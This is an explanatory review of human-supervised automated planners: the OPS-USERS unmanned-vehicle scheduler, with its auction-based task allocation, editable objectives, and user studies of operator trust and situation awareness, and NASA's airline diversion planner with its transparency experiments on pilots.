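The operator supervises a fixed-wing aircraft, a helicopter, a boat and an armed fixed-wing aircraft. The vehicles search an area of land and water for moving tanks and boats, track the ones they find and attack hostile ones if the operator approves.

When a vehicle detects a target, the software alerts the operator. The operator looks at the sensor information, labels the target hostile, friendly or unknown, and gives it a high, medium or low priority. If the target is hostile, one or more vehicles track it until the armed aircraft can attack it.

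Only the operator may identify targets and approve weapon launches. The operator must also accept each new plan before the vehicles receive it. The software handles refuelling by itself. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes this as a way to reduce the operator's workload.

A simulated command centre sends the operator instructions and intelligence through a chat window. It might forbid attacks for ten minutes or report that an unknown target is friendly. The planner has no access to these messages, so a change in priorities affects the plan only if the operator acts on it.

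### Where the vehicles look

The operator and the software share the work of searching. The software divides the map into cells and gives each one a probability of containing an undetected target. When a vehicle observes a fraction f of a cell, the software multiplies that cell's probability by 1 − f. For example, a probability of 0.10 falls to 0.04 after a vehicle observes 60% of the cell. Because targets move, the software also shifts some probability between neighbouring cells over time. The operator's map shows the uncertain areas in grey.

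A vehicle with spare time before its next task can search for new targets. Its software chooses the path most likely to reveal them, but looks only four waypoints ahead because the amount of calculation grows exponentially with path length. The vehicle may therefore keep searching nearby when a more promising area lies further away. In *Decentralized planning for autonomous agents cooperating in complex missions*, Whitten compared this local search with one that planned further ahead, and the longer-range search found more targets in simulation.

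The operator can make up for the short horizon by right-clicking on a distant part of the map to create a search task there, with an optional priority and time window. Cummings and colleagues expected human judgement to help most with these tasks, since a person may have a good idea of where a target could be hiding.

Tracking needs less help. A vehicle usually observes a target for a while, leaves to do something else and comes back later. The software schedules the return based on how fast uncertainty about the target's position is growing. If it grows too large, the software treats the target as lost, and the vehicles have to find it again.

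### How the vehicles divide the tasks

The operator and the ground station software together select the tasks for the plan. Once the operator accepts a plan, the ground station sends the vehicles a prioritized task list, which they divide among themselves, as Clare explains in the 2013 thesis.

Each vehicle carries its own copy of the planning software, so the vehicles can swap tasks quickly when conditions change and carry on if they lose contact with the ground station. Because no single vehicle plans for the whole group, the loss of one does not stop the others from planning.

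They divide the tasks using the consensus-based bundle algorithm, a kind of auction that alternates between two phases. Choi, Brunet and How (2009) introduced it for fleets of autonomous vehicles in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*.

In the first phase, each vehicle builds a bundle, an ordered list of tasks that it could carry out. It starts with the task that would add most to the score of its own plan, then adds the task that would contribute most after that, and so on. Its bid for each task is the marginal gain:

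bid = score of the plan with the task − score of the plan without it

In the second phase, neighbouring vehicles compare bids, and the highest bidder keeps each task. A vehicle that loses a task removes it from its bundle, along with any tasks it added afterwards, because it calculated its bids for those later tasks assuming it would also do the lost one. It then bids again. The rounds continue until no two vehicles claim the same task.

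Suppose a plane and a helicopter must divide three tasks: tracking a truck, searching a valley and tracking a boat. The plane would gain 10 points from tracking the truck and another 7 from then searching the valley. Tracking the boat after that would add only 2, because the plane would reach it late. The helicopter is closer to the valley and would gain 9 points from searching it. Tracking the boat as well would add 5, and the truck another 3.

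| Round | Task | Plane's bid | Helicopter's bid | Highest bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Truck | 10 | 3 | Plane |
| 1 | Valley | 7 | 9 | Helicopter |
| 1 | Boat | 2 | 5 | Helicopter |
| 2 | Boat | 6 | 5 | Plane |

The plane loses the valley in the first round, so it withdraws its bid for the boat and recalculates. Without the detour to the valley it would reach the boat sooner, so the boat is now worth 6 points to it, more than the helicopter's 5. The helicopter cannot outbid the plane for either the boat or the truck, so the auction ends with the plane tracking both while the helicopter searches the valley. The total score is 10 + 6 + 9 = 25, one point more than if the first round had been final.

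The vehicles need to exchange only their bids to divide the tasks. The plane does not have to know the helicopter's position or fuel level, because the helicopter's software has already factored both into its bid. Cummings and colleagues report that the method could plan for four vehicles and ten tasks in less than a second. It always reaches an assignment without conflicts, as long as any two vehicles can exchange messages, directly or through others.

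An assignment without conflicts may still be poor. Suppose each vehicle has time for only one task. The plane would gain 10 points from the truck or 9 from the valley, while the helicopter would gain 9 from the truck or 1 from the valley. The plane bids 10 for the truck and wins it, which leaves the helicopter with the valley and gives a total of 11. The opposite assignment would score 18. An operator who noticed this would want to swap the two vehicles, but OPS-USERS had no command for that.

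### Comparing three schedules

The main display is the map, which has a "Replan" button and a graph comparing the score of the current plan with the predicted score of the planner's latest proposal. When a proposal scores at least 5% better than the current plan, the button flashes green and the operator hears an alert. An earlier version used a threshold of 10%. With the lower threshold, operators hear about smaller improvements but are interrupted more often.

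The operator can press the button at any time, with or without a prompt. It opens the schedule comparison tool, which shows three schedules side by side:

- **Current** (grey, on the left) is the schedule that the vehicles are following.
- **Working** (blue, in the middle) is the schedule that the operator can change.
- **Proposed** (green, on the right) is the planner's latest suggestion.

Each schedule appears as a coloured shape. A grid in the upper half shows how much of the map the vehicles would search, and a ladder underneath shows the percentage of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks the schedule includes. More colour means the vehicles would do more, so an operator can compare schedules at a glance.

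The working schedule starts as a copy of the proposed one. The operator can accept it unchanged, change it before accepting, or cancel and leave the vehicles on their current schedule.

### Dragging in a task

To change the working schedule, the operator drags an unassigned task into a large triangle in the middle of the screen. The planner then tries to build a new schedule that includes the task, and the blue shape changes to show the result.

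Suppose the proposed schedule leaves out a harbour search. The operator drags the search into the triangle, and the working schedule's figure for low-priority tasks falls from 100% to 50%. The operator now knows that searching the harbour would displace half of the low-priority tasks, and can decide whether to accept this before any vehicle changes course.

The drag is at first a sensitivity analysis. If the operator then accepts the working schedule, it also modifies the plan directly. Clare's 2010 thesis calls the drag a "what-if" sensitivity analysis tool and also describes it as a way to modify the plan by adding a constraint.

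Combining the tools makes the interface simpler but the operator's behaviour harder to interpret. Someone who drags the harbour search into the schedule may want to see how it would affect the other tasks, or may already have decided that it must go ahead. Researchers can't reliably infer which from whether the operator later accepted the schedule, because a person may accept a change that began as a test or abandon one that they wanted.

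The operator also has less control than a PATH user had over a lunar route. A waypoint in PATH stayed where the user put it, whereas an operator in OPS-USERS can only request a task, which the planner may fail to fit in. If the planner does fit it in, an auction among the vehicles still determines which of them will do it.

Operators could not assign a task to a particular vehicle. The closest option was a loiter task, which sent the armed aircraft to circle over a chosen spot. Only that aircraft did this job, so creating the task was almost the same as choosing the vehicle. An operator who wanted the helicopter to do an ordinary search could only create the search task and hope that the helicopter made the highest bid.

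The designers restricted control in this way on purpose. Cummings and colleagues argue that one person can supervise several vehicles only by setting goals for the group, because directing each vehicle would take too much attention. But the restriction also prevented operators from exploring some of the most natural questions about a plan. They could ask what would happen if the vehicles searched the harbour, but not if the helicopter searched it instead of the plane.

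### Five goals to switch on or off

The original version of OPS-USERS had an objective function that operators could not change. It favoured schedules that included many tasks, especially high-priority ones, and that limited the time vehicles spent switching between tasks. For the editable version, Clare and colleagues replaced this function with five quantities that operators could select in a panel labelled "Plan Priorities".

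- **Area coverage** makes the vehicles search as much unexplored ground as possible.
- **Search/loiter tasks** measures the share of the operator's own search and loiter requests that the schedule includes.
- **Target tracking** measures the share of known targets that the vehicles will track.
- **Hostile destruction** measures the share of eligible hostile targets that the armed aircraft will attack. A target is eligible once another vehicle is tracking it.
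- **Fuel efficiency** makes the vehicles travel more slowly so that they refuel less often.

The operator could not easily work out the fuel setting's trade-off from its name. At top speed, the simulated aircraft flew 1.6 times as fast as at cruising speed but burned fuel 2.5 times as quickly, so a trip took 37.5% less time and used about 56% more fuel.

Operators could also misunderstand "area coverage". When an operator selected it alone, the vehicles ignored the operator's search tasks and followed their own search algorithm. They also stopped actively tracking targets they had already found. An operator who wanted the vehicles to explore a neglected corner of the map might reasonably select area coverage and create a search task there, but the vehicles would carry out that task only if the operator had selected search/loiter tasks.

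Clare and colleagues built two versions of the panel. One had checkboxes, which let the operator select any combination of the five quantities, including none, for a total of 32 settings. The other had radio buttons, which allow only one selection at a time, for a total of five.

Neither version let operators enter a number. Clare wanted to avoid anchoring, people's tendency to adjust too little from a starting value. If a slider had started at 0.5, operators who needed 0.9 might have stopped at 0.7. The on-off design prevents this, but operators cannot specify that tracking matters twice as much as coverage.

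The planner gave each quantity selected in the panel a weight of 1.0 and each unselected one a weight of 0.05. Clare chose these values after pilot tests, looking for settings that made the vehicles behave as people expected. Hostile destruction instead had a weight of 0 when unselected, so that the planner would not schedule attacks without the operator's permission.

### How a selection changes the plan

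Clare gives the weights but does not set out the formula that combines them. The simplest possibility is a weighted sum, which the following invented example assumes. Plan 1 scores 0.8 for coverage and 0.3 for tracking, and plan 2 scores 0.5 and 0.9. The plans are equal on the other three quantities, so these do not affect the comparison. If the operator selects only coverage, the scores are

plan 1: 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.815

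plan 2: 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.545

and the planner recommends plan 1. Other selections reverse the result.

| Selected | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Recommended plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.815 | 0.545 | 1 |
| Tracking | 0.34 | 0.925 | 2 |
| Both | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |

The selection also affects when the planner prompts the operator. Suppose the vehicles are following plan 1. Plan 2 scores about 27% better when both quantities are selected, which is more than enough to make the button flash, but it scores worse when only coverage is selected, and the button stays dark. A flashing button therefore means that the planner has found a better plan under the current settings, which may be out of date.

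An unselected quantity still has a small influence on the plan. If tracking is unselected, its weight is 0.05, and the planner will give up coverage only for a gain in tracking more than 20 times as large. In practice, tracking would mostly matter when plans have nearly identical coverage. The panel doesn't show this influence because it displays the quantity as off.

A third plan, plan 3, might score 0.75 on both quantities. If the operator selected either coverage or tracking alone, its total would be 0.7875 and it would lose to one of the other plans. If the operator selected both, its total would be 1.5 and it would win. An operator can therefore get this compromise with checkboxes but not with radio buttons, which allow only one quantity to be selected at a time.

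A subtler problem with checkboxes is that equal weights do not guarantee equal influence. Suppose every available plan scores between 0.60 and 0.65 for coverage but between 0.2 and 0.9 for tracking. With both selected, coverage can change the total by at most 0.05 and tracking by up to 0.7, so tracking will decide nearly every comparison. An operator who knows that the weights are equal could easily conclude that the planner is leaving coverage out.

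### When to change the goal and when to change the plan

Suppose the command centre announces that the vehicles must not lose any targets, and the proposed schedule leaves six targets untracked. The operator could drag in the six tracking tasks one by one, watching which other tasks disappear each time. Selecting target tracking as an objective instead might bring most of the six into the next proposal at once.

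Clare expected an editable objective to save time because a planner whose objective differs from the operator's goals keeps proposing schedules that the operator has to repair. Once the two match, the first proposal should be closer to what the operator wants, and the operator should need fewer what-if queries. This prediction came from a model of how people and planners make decisions together, and it assumes that the operator knows which quantity to select.

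Dragging is still better for acting on a single hunch. An operator who suspects that a target is hiding in the harbour can send a vehicle there without changing the priorities of the whole mission.

### What the operator could not see

The schedule comparison tool showed operators a plan's proposed actions and some of its predicted results, but left out most of the planner's reasoning and constraints, which make up level 2 of Chen and colleagues' three levels of transparency.

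The auction was the largest omission. Operators could see which tasks remained unassigned, but not the bids that determined which vehicle got each task. If the plane flew past a truck and the helicopter came from further away to track it, the operator could not tell whether the plane was low on fuel, had a more valuable task ahead or had narrowly lost the auction. The proposed schedule was also partly a forecast, because the ground station had to predict how the vehicles would bid.

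The vehicles' search and tracking methods were also hard to infer from the map. A vehicle that left a hostile target might seem to have abandoned it, although its software had already scheduled a return. A vehicle that circled in a familiar area might look broken when it was only searching within its four-waypoint horizon.

Training did little to fill these gaps. Clare and colleagues kept the tutorial and practice session simple so that a beginner could become proficient within 45 minutes. They acknowledge that participants knew little about how the algorithm worked and were probably unaware of some of its variables and constraints. They expect future operators to have similarly limited knowledge.

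The window for approving attacks had no option to postpone, which could cause confusion. The operator could only approve the attack or cancel it, and cancelling changed the target's label from hostile to unknown. An operator who agreed that a target was hostile but had orders to wait therefore had to give it a label they knew was wrong, then remember to correct it later. Operators with an editable objective could avoid the problem by leaving hostile destruction unselected, but those with the original objective could not.

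What-if queries had a similar gap. When the planner could not fit in a task, the task popped back out of the triangle without an explanation. Cummings and colleagues list three possible causes: too little time, too little fuel or a conflict with higher-priority tasks. Depending on the cause, an operator might give up on a target that no vehicle can reach in time, try again after a vehicle has refuelled, or raise the task's priority. Clare later recommended that the interface show or announce the reason for each refusal.

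## What thirty operators did with the scheduler, and whether they trusted it

Clare and colleagues tested OPS-USERS with 30 people, most of them students. Only one had served in the military. Ten participants used the original fixed objective, ten used the radio buttons and ten used the checkboxes. All 30 could compare schedules and drag in tasks.

### Two missions with different orders

After a tutorial, a practice session and a short quiz, each participant flew two 20-minute missions. Each mission began with ten moving targets hidden on the map. Four of these had no clear identity when a vehicle found them, and later messages revealed that two were hostile and two friendly. The participant with the best results won a $100 gift card.

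In one mission, the orders were to track every target found and destroy the hostile ones, and they stayed the same throughout. In the other, the orders changed every five minutes.

| Minutes | Orders |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Cover as much area as possible. Tracking is a low priority. Do not destroy any targets. |
| 5–10 | Search the two southern quarters of the map, then track known targets. Do not destroy any targets. |
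| 10–15 | Do not lose any targets. After that, save fuel, then destroy hostile targets. |
| 15–20 | Destroy all hostile targets. |

The researchers assessed situation awareness by sending participants questions about the mission through the chat window and by checking whether they labeled unknown targets correctly once the intelligence arrived. After each mission, participants rated their workload, performance, confidence and satisfaction with the planner's plans on five-point scales.

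### Similar results with all three interfaces

The averages come from Clare's 2010 thesis on the same experiment. In each pair, the first figure is for the mission with stable orders and the second is for the mission with changing orders.

| Measure | Fixed objective | Radio buttons | Checkboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | 61% / 60% | 62% / 61% | 64% / 63% |
| Targets found | 72% / 90% | 87% / 91% | 84% / 89% |
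| Time that targets were under observation | 90% / 88% | 85% / 85% | 91% / 89% |
| Hostile targets destroyed, out of five | 2.7 / – | 3.5 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.9 |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. This is surprising, because people with an editable objective could adapt the planner to new orders, and the researchers had chosen the five quantities to match what they would measure.

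With only ten people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Under stable orders, the fixed-objective group found 72% of the targets, well below the other two groups. The gap disappeared in the mission where the orders changed, and the significance test combined both missions.

One figure is missing from the table because the approval window had no option to postpone. During the ban on attacks, the fixed planner kept prompting participants to approve destroying hostile targets. They had to press "Cancel", and many never changed the target's label back from unknown to hostile. All ten people in the fixed-objective group pressed the button at least once during the mission with changing orders, and nine pressed it at least twice. The other two groups pressed it once in total across all their missions. Clare therefore excluded the fixed-objective group from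 the comparison of destroyed targets for the mission with changing orders.

An editable objective did help when the orders named a single goal. In the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, radio-button users found an average of 7.0 targets, compared with 5.9 for checkbox users and 5.8 for the fixed-objective group. Differences this large would occur about 2% of the time if the interfaces had no effect (p = 0.02).

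Checkbox users could have matched the radio-button users' settings by selecting only area coverage. The radio buttons may have helped because they kept people from adding goals that the orders had made less important.

All three groups found more targets when the orders changed, even though they were busier. Clare suggests that the new orders reminded people of their goals, but also that one mission may have been easier.

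### Why radio-button users kept changing the objective

Radio-button users changed the objective an average of 28.3 times per mission, about once every 42 seconds, while checkbox users changed it 12.4 times (p < 0.001). Radio-button users made at least one change in 67% of their visits to the schedule comparison tool, compared with 36% for checkbox users.

Operators who wanted the vehicles to track targets and save fuel could keep both objectives selected if they had checkboxes, but with radio buttons they had to switch between the two and look for an acceptable plan each time. Clare and colleagues describe this switching as what-if queries that the interface forced operators to make. Four of the ten radio-button users complained in writing about being limited to one choice.

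Operators who make many queries may be working around a control that cannot express what they want, so a high number of queries does not necessarily mean that they are curious about the planner or learning much from it.

Clare found that people who made more of these changes in total covered more ground, but those who made more per visit covered less. At a given number of changes per visit, a higher total mostly means more visits, so the people who did well may just have replanned more often.

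Three participants, all using radio buttons, broke the rules of engagement by destroying a hostile target during the ban. The armed aircraft would attack only if the operator had selected hostile destruction and then approved the launch, so each of the three participants must have made two errors. The fixed-objective group received repeated requests to attack during the ban and never approved one.

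Clare and colleagues think the extra switching probably gave radio-button users more chances to make a mistake, but they also mention inexperience and poor training as possible causes. Three cases are too few to tell, because even if the interface made no difference, all three rule-breakers would come from the same group about 9% of the time.

### Awareness and response times

The checkbox group had the best situation awareness. In the mission with changing orders, its members answered 19 of 20 chat questions correctly, compared with 17 for the radio-button group and 14 for the fixed-objective group.

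| Measure | Fixed objective | Radio buttons | Checkboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to chat questions | 80% / 70% | 75% / 85% | 95% / 95% |
| Unknown targets correctly relabelled | 40% / 47% | 63% / 77% | 65% / 90% |

Clare and colleagues suggest that choosing objectives kept people more involved in managing the mission's goals. To choose well, an operator has to notice when the orders or the situation change.

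The cancel button may also explain part of the difference in relabelling, since it gave the fixed-objective group extra unknown targets to deal with. But this group also did worse under stable orders, when participants had no ban on attacks to enforce, so the button cannot explain the whole difference.

Some responses were also faster with an editable objective. Just under four minutes into the mission with changing orders, people who had one answered a chat question in about 9 seconds, while the fixed-objective group took 22. Near the end, checkbox users took about 6 seconds and the fixed-objective group 11.5. Clare and colleagues take this as a sign that people with an editable objective had more attention to spare. The fixed-objective group's earlier delay may again be partly due to the unwanted attack requests, which people who could switch hostile destruction off didn't have to deal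 with.

The groups did not differ in how quickly they created search tasks on request, or in any response time under stable orders. They were busy for similar amounts of time and rated their workload about the same, so the extra controls at least did not seem to burden people.

### Confidence in their own plans

Checkbox users gave themselves the highest ratings for both performance and confidence.

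| Rating from 1 to 5 | Fixed objective | Radio buttons | Checkboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own performance | 2.8 / 3.0 | 3.1 / 3.2 | 3.9 / 3.7 |
| Confidence | 2.6 / 2.6 | 2.9 / 2.8 | 3.7 / 3.2 |

Yet the groups were equally satisfied with the planner's plans. This may be because the confidence question was about "the plans that you created", while the satisfaction question was about the plans created by the automated planner. The checkboxes seem to have made people more confident in their own work without improving their opinion of the software.

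Checkbox users rated their own performance almost a full point higher than the fixed-objective group did, but there was no significant difference in mission results, so their extra confidence was not clearly justified. They may have been thinking of things they did do better, such as keeping track of the situation. They may also have felt more successful because they had more control. This would fit with Forest and colleagues' finding that participants preferred the interface with the most control.

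The statistics for the ratings and for situation awareness look stronger than they are, because the tests treated the 60 missions as if 60 different people had flown them, when 30 participants had each flown two. Two high ratings from one self-assured person are weaker evidence than high ratings from two people.

In the extreme case, every participant would score the same in both missions, so the second mission would add no information. The test statistics would then fall by about half, which would raise the p-values considerably.

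| Difference between groups | Reported p-value | p-value in the extreme case |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated performance | < 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Confidence | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Relabelling unknown targets | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| Answers to chat questions | 0.046 | 0.22 |

People's scores varied between missions, so the right values probably lie in between. The test for the difference in the number of objective changes does not have this problem, because it took account of the repeated missions.

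The researchers also ran about 36 tests, by Clare's count, of which one or two would probably come out significant by chance. Clare found that under a stricter threshold that allows for this, the difference in objective changes and the checkbox group's higher self-ratings compared with the fixed-objective group would still be significant, but the differences in situation awareness would not.

### When plans did not look logical

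In written comments, one participant with the fixed objective called the planner fast but not optimal. A radio-button user could not understand why it left tasks unassigned while some vehicles seemed idle. A checkbox user wrote, "I feel like a lot is hidden from me in the decision making", and described having to trick the planner into doing things.

Clare and colleagues conclude that operators trusted the planner less when its plans did not seem logical to them, regardless of how good the plans were. This happened even though the researchers had tried to make the planner more transparent with sensitivity analysis, an editable objective and a way to modify the plan.

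Other comments help explain what people found illogical. Just over half of the participants disagreed with the planner's choices and wanted to assign vehicles to particular tasks, which the interface did not allow. Three of the 20 people with an editable objective thought the planner favoured some quantities over others, although the experimenters had told them that selected quantities had equal weights. These three could well have been right, because quantities with equal weights can still affect the plan by different amounts.

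These comments are good evidence that some operators still found the planner opaque, but much weaker evidence that trust fell. The researchers did not use a trust scale, and none of the survey questions mentioned trust. To show a decrease, they would have needed to measure trust before and after an operator saw a puzzling plan. Clare's thesis describes the same comments as signs of frustration.

The researchers also had no independent measure of how good the plans were, so they could not tell whether participants' complaints were fair. The paper contrasts participants' perceptions with the algorithm's "optimized solutions", but Clare's 2013 thesis calls the algorithm "provably good, but suboptimal". In a benchmark run where the operator simply followed the automation, the vehicles covered 56.2% of the map. Participants in a later experiment covered 63.0% on average and beat the benchmark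 in 80 of 96 missions. People who thought the vehicles were searching in the wrong place may therefore have been right.

The experiment also cannot show that the three tools failed to build trust, because every group could make what-if queries and modify the plan. People without these tools might have trusted the planner even less. A group that could only accept or reject the proposed schedule would have provided a comparison.

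The researchers varied only one tool, the editable objective, and concluded that letting operators select several objectives "can aid in developing this trust". This is consistent with their other observation, since a tool could raise trust in general even if an odd-looking plan still lowered it. But the main evidence for their conclusion is that checkbox users rated their own performance and their own plans more highly. The survey question closest to trust in the planner was about satisfaction with its plans, and the groups did not differ on it.

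### Agreeing to consider a new plan

How operators respond to the planner's prompts shows their reliance on it more directly. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) studied this on a test bed of the same kind in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*. They compared three rates at which the software prompted operators to consider a new plan.

Rapid replanning could overload operators, which made the whole system perform worse. Operators who did poorly tended to ignore the software's prompts to replan and instead replanned rapidly at times of their own choosing, which added to their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. They also tended to have negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft. Operators with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the software and got better results.

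Participants chose which prompts to accept, so it is hard to separate cause from effect. Ignoring prompts may have led to poor results, or people who were already struggling may have had no time for them.

A follow-up experiment, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, let operators adjust how often the software prompted them. Most did so, and they favoured particular intervals whatever rate they started with. An operator who ignores a prompt may therefore trust the plan but prefer to review it less often, say every two minutes instead of every 30 seconds.

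### Reading other people's opinions first

The 2012 experiment did not show whether trust in the scheduler changed or whether any change mattered. *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Cummings and Repenning, 2015) describes an experiment that measured trust directly. It used priming, which means giving people information beforehand to influence their later responses.

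In the experiment described in Clare's 2013 thesis, the 48 participants completed the usual tutorial. Sixteen then read six favourable comments by earlier users, who called the planner fast, intuitive and smart. Another 16 read six unfavourable comments, such as that it made poor decisions or that the user wished they could assign tasks by hand. The last 16 read no comments. Participants rated their trust in the planner from 1 to 7 every two minutes during their two missions and completed an established 12-question trust survey at the end.

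During the missions, operators who had read favourable comments gave trust ratings about 15% higher than those who had read nothing and 24% higher than those who had read unfavourable comments. Unfavourable comments did not lower trust significantly compared with reading nothing. By the final survey the three groups no longer differed, so working with the planner seems to have removed the comments' effect.

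Everyone used the same planner, so it did not cause these differences in trust. A designer who compared only the groups' trust ratings might think one group had a better planner or a more transparent interface.

Average trust fell during the missions. When Clare asked about this afterwards, 42% of participants said their trust had decreased, 17% said it had increased, and many of the rest said it had gone both up and down. Participants' reasons resembled the comments from 2012. They lost trust when the planner failed to assign a task or sent a vehicle along an unexpected path.

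This is better evidence of falling trust than the earlier comments, but it does not show that people ignored the quality of the plans. Participants also thought the system performed less well as the mission went on, and Clare believes they were right, so some of the loss of trust may have been reasonable.

One participant said their trust increased when they could see how the assignments changed with the plan priorities. Designers of editable objectives hope for this effect, but this is only one person's account.

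Clare also showed participants a graph of how much of the map the vehicles had covered, with a reference line that supposedly showed the average of previous users. The line ended at 53% of the map for half of the participants and at 77% for the other half. People with the higher line were 30% less confident about their performance, and most of them wrote about feeling pressure or frustration. But they trusted the planner as much as the others did and covered no more ground. Confidence and trust can evidently change separately, which is another reason not to treat the confidence ratings from 2012 as a measure of trust.

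### Less trust, more intervention and more mistakes

Before the experiment, Clare predicted the effects of priming with a computer model of how people and planners work together. The model assumed that people with less trust would step in more often and make up for the planner's weaknesses. It predicted that the vehicles would cover 68.6% of the map for people who read unfavourable comments, 62.7% for those who read nothing and 60.3% for those who read favourable ones.

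In the experiment, the three groups covered almost exactly the same amount of ground (p = 0.98), but they differed in how often they destroyed the wrong target or attacked when the orders forbade it. This happened in 14 of the 96 missions, 11 of which were flown by people who had read unfavourable comments.

Clare favors the explanation that these participants had less attention to spare. They were slower to answer two of the chat questions, and they may have missed an order or mislabelled a target. If so, distrust also harmed work outside the planner's job, because operators always labelled targets and approved attacks themselves.

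The predicted effect did appear among the 18 participants who played video games at least weekly. In this group, those who read unfavourable comments covered 66.0% of the map and those who read favourable ones covered 59.6%, a relative difference of about 10%. The gamers who read unfavourable comments also replanned more often, spent less time considering each plan and created more search tasks.

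Less trust therefore made these gamers more active users of the planner. This fits the 2010 finding that people with gaming experience did well by cooperating with the software. Someone can doubt a planner's proposals and still keep requesting better ones instead of ignoring its prompts.

For people who seldom or never played, the comments changed trust ratings but had no significant effect on behaviour or performance. Designers therefore cannot assume that changing operators' trust in a planner will change how they use it.

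In 2015, Clare and colleagues called the effect of trust on performance substantial and concluded that gamers are more likely to over-trust automation. Both claims go further than the evidence. The 10% difference comes from 11 people, six who read favourable comments and five who read unfavourable ones. It was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086), even though the test counted their 22 missions separately. Gamers started with more trust than other participants but covered just as much ground overall, so their trust was not obviously excessive.

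The case for lower trust also depends on this particular planner. Its vehicles searched with a short horizon, so operators could usually improve on its plans by sending the vehicles to neglected parts of the map. With a planner that searched better, the same interventions might have made the results worse. Because everyone used the same planner, the experiment cannot show whether the gamers who intervened more had become better at recognising a poor plan or were just more inclined to override any plan.

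## An airline diversion planner with visible reasons and adjustable weights

NASA tested its diversion planner on airline pilots and dispatchers, who already had their own ways of choosing an airport, whereas most of the people who tried OPS-USERS in 2012 were students doing an unfamiliar job. The researchers first showed the pilots and dispatchers more of the planner's reasoning and later let them change its weights.

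The Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner (ACFP) recommends where an airliner should land when it cannot reach its destination, for example because of a storm, a fire on board or a sick passenger. NASA developed it for reduced crew operations, in which a single pilot flies with help from software and an operator on the ground. In *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*, Kranich, Sen and Pötters (2026) call pilots' acceptance of such operations a critical challenge.

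### From weather and runways to a recommended airport

The planner evaluates runways within 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) of the aircraft. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, list the main factors in its evaluation. For the flight to the airport, these include distance, turns and weather. For the approach, they include cloud and visibility, terrain and the number of people living under the flight path, in case of a crash. For the landing, they include the runway's length, width and surface, the braking conditions, the crosswind and the aircraft's landing speed.

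The planner uses these factors to estimate the risk of diverting to each runway and recommends the runway with the lowest risk. Without it, an operator would have to collect the same information from weather reports and charts and weigh it under time pressure.

The planner can also display the probability that the aircraft will land on the first attempt. As Lyons, Sadler and colleagues (2017) explain in *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design*, a figure of 55% means a 45% chance that the pilot will have to break off the approach and try again, not a 45% chance of crashing. This figure can't reflect everything the planner considers. For example, the number of people under the flight path affects how much harm a crash would do, but not whether the aircraft lands.

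### Three displays with increasing detail

In Sadler and colleagues' experiment, 12 commercial pilots acted as the ground operator. Each pilot worked through six scenarios set in and around Colorado and had to land six aircraft in each one under time pressure. They used each of three displays for two scenarios, in an order that varied between pilots.

- The **baseline** display showed the recommended airport and runway, the runway's length, the type of approach and the distance.
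- The **value** display added the probability of landing on the first attempt.
- The **logic** display added statements that explained this probability, covering the flight to the airport, the approach and the landing.

With any of the displays, pilots could look up the weather reports and charts that the planner had used, or ask it to evaluate a different airport. The best available runway had a success probability between 0.8 and 1.0 for half of the aircraft, and only 0.4 to 0.65 for the other half.

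The design draws on Chen and colleagues' three levels of transparency: what the software is doing, why, and what to expect next. They adapted the levels from engineer Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness. Endsley's model requires all three levels for the best awareness, but in Chen and colleagues' scheme the operator's needs can vary. Reading the reasons could even do harm if it delays an urgent decision.

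Sadler and colleagues class the reasons as level 2 ("why") and the probability as level 3 ("what next"), but their displays added the probability first. The experiment can therefore show whether reasons help a pilot who already has the probability, but not what effect the reasons would have on their own.

### Higher trust and less checking

After using each display, pilots rated their agreement with seven statements on a scale from 1 to 7, including that they would feel comfortable relying on the planner's recommendations in the future. Average trust was highest with the logic display and lowest with the baseline display. Both papers plot the averages but don't give the numbers.

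The differences were statistically significant (F(2, 22) = 4.39, p ≈ 0.025). However, neither paper reports a comparison between individual displays, so it is unclear whether the reasons raised trust any further than the probability alone did.

In their analysis of 13 pilots' trust ratings, Lyons and colleagues also found that pilots rated the baseline display lower if they had already used one of the others. Some of the difference in trust may therefore reflect annoyance at losing useful information.

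Pilots' behaviour also changed. Each baseline percentage in the table is based on 72 decisions, and the ranges give the results for the value and logic displays.

| Behaviour | Risk of recommended diversion | Baseline display | Value and logic displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the weather report or charts | Low | About 62% | 28–34% |
| Checked the weather report or charts | High | 65% | 41–44% |
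| Looked into other airports | Low | 74% | 37–38% |
| Looked into other airports | High | 73% | 76–78% |

Pilots who were shown the probability checked the planner's sources less often (p = 0.015). They also looked into fewer alternatives when the risk was low (p = 0.018), but not when it was high. Showing them the reasons as well made almost no further difference to either behaviour. This fits Chen and colleagues' suggestion that operators in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

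The abstract of Sadler and colleagues' paper also reports that pilots agreed with the planner more often as transparency increased, but the results show no significant effect (p > 0.10). Pilots accepted 79% of recommendations with the baseline display. With the other two displays, they accepted up to 95% of low-risk recommendations but as few as 73% of high-risk ones.

Six of the 12 pilots accepted every high-risk recommendation when they saw only the probability, compared with two when they also saw the reasons. The sample is too small to prove much, but reasons may sometimes give an operator grounds to reject a recommendation.

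### No bad recommendations to catch

Checking less was probably sensible in this experiment. The planner always recommended the runway it rated safest, so a pilot who kept looking could find only options it rated worse. By not looking for alternatives when an aircraft was at low risk, pilots had more time for the other aircraft.

The probability also helped pilots decide where to spend that time. With the baseline display, they looked into alternatives about equally often for low-risk and high-risk aircraft, which suggests they had not noticed the difference in risk.

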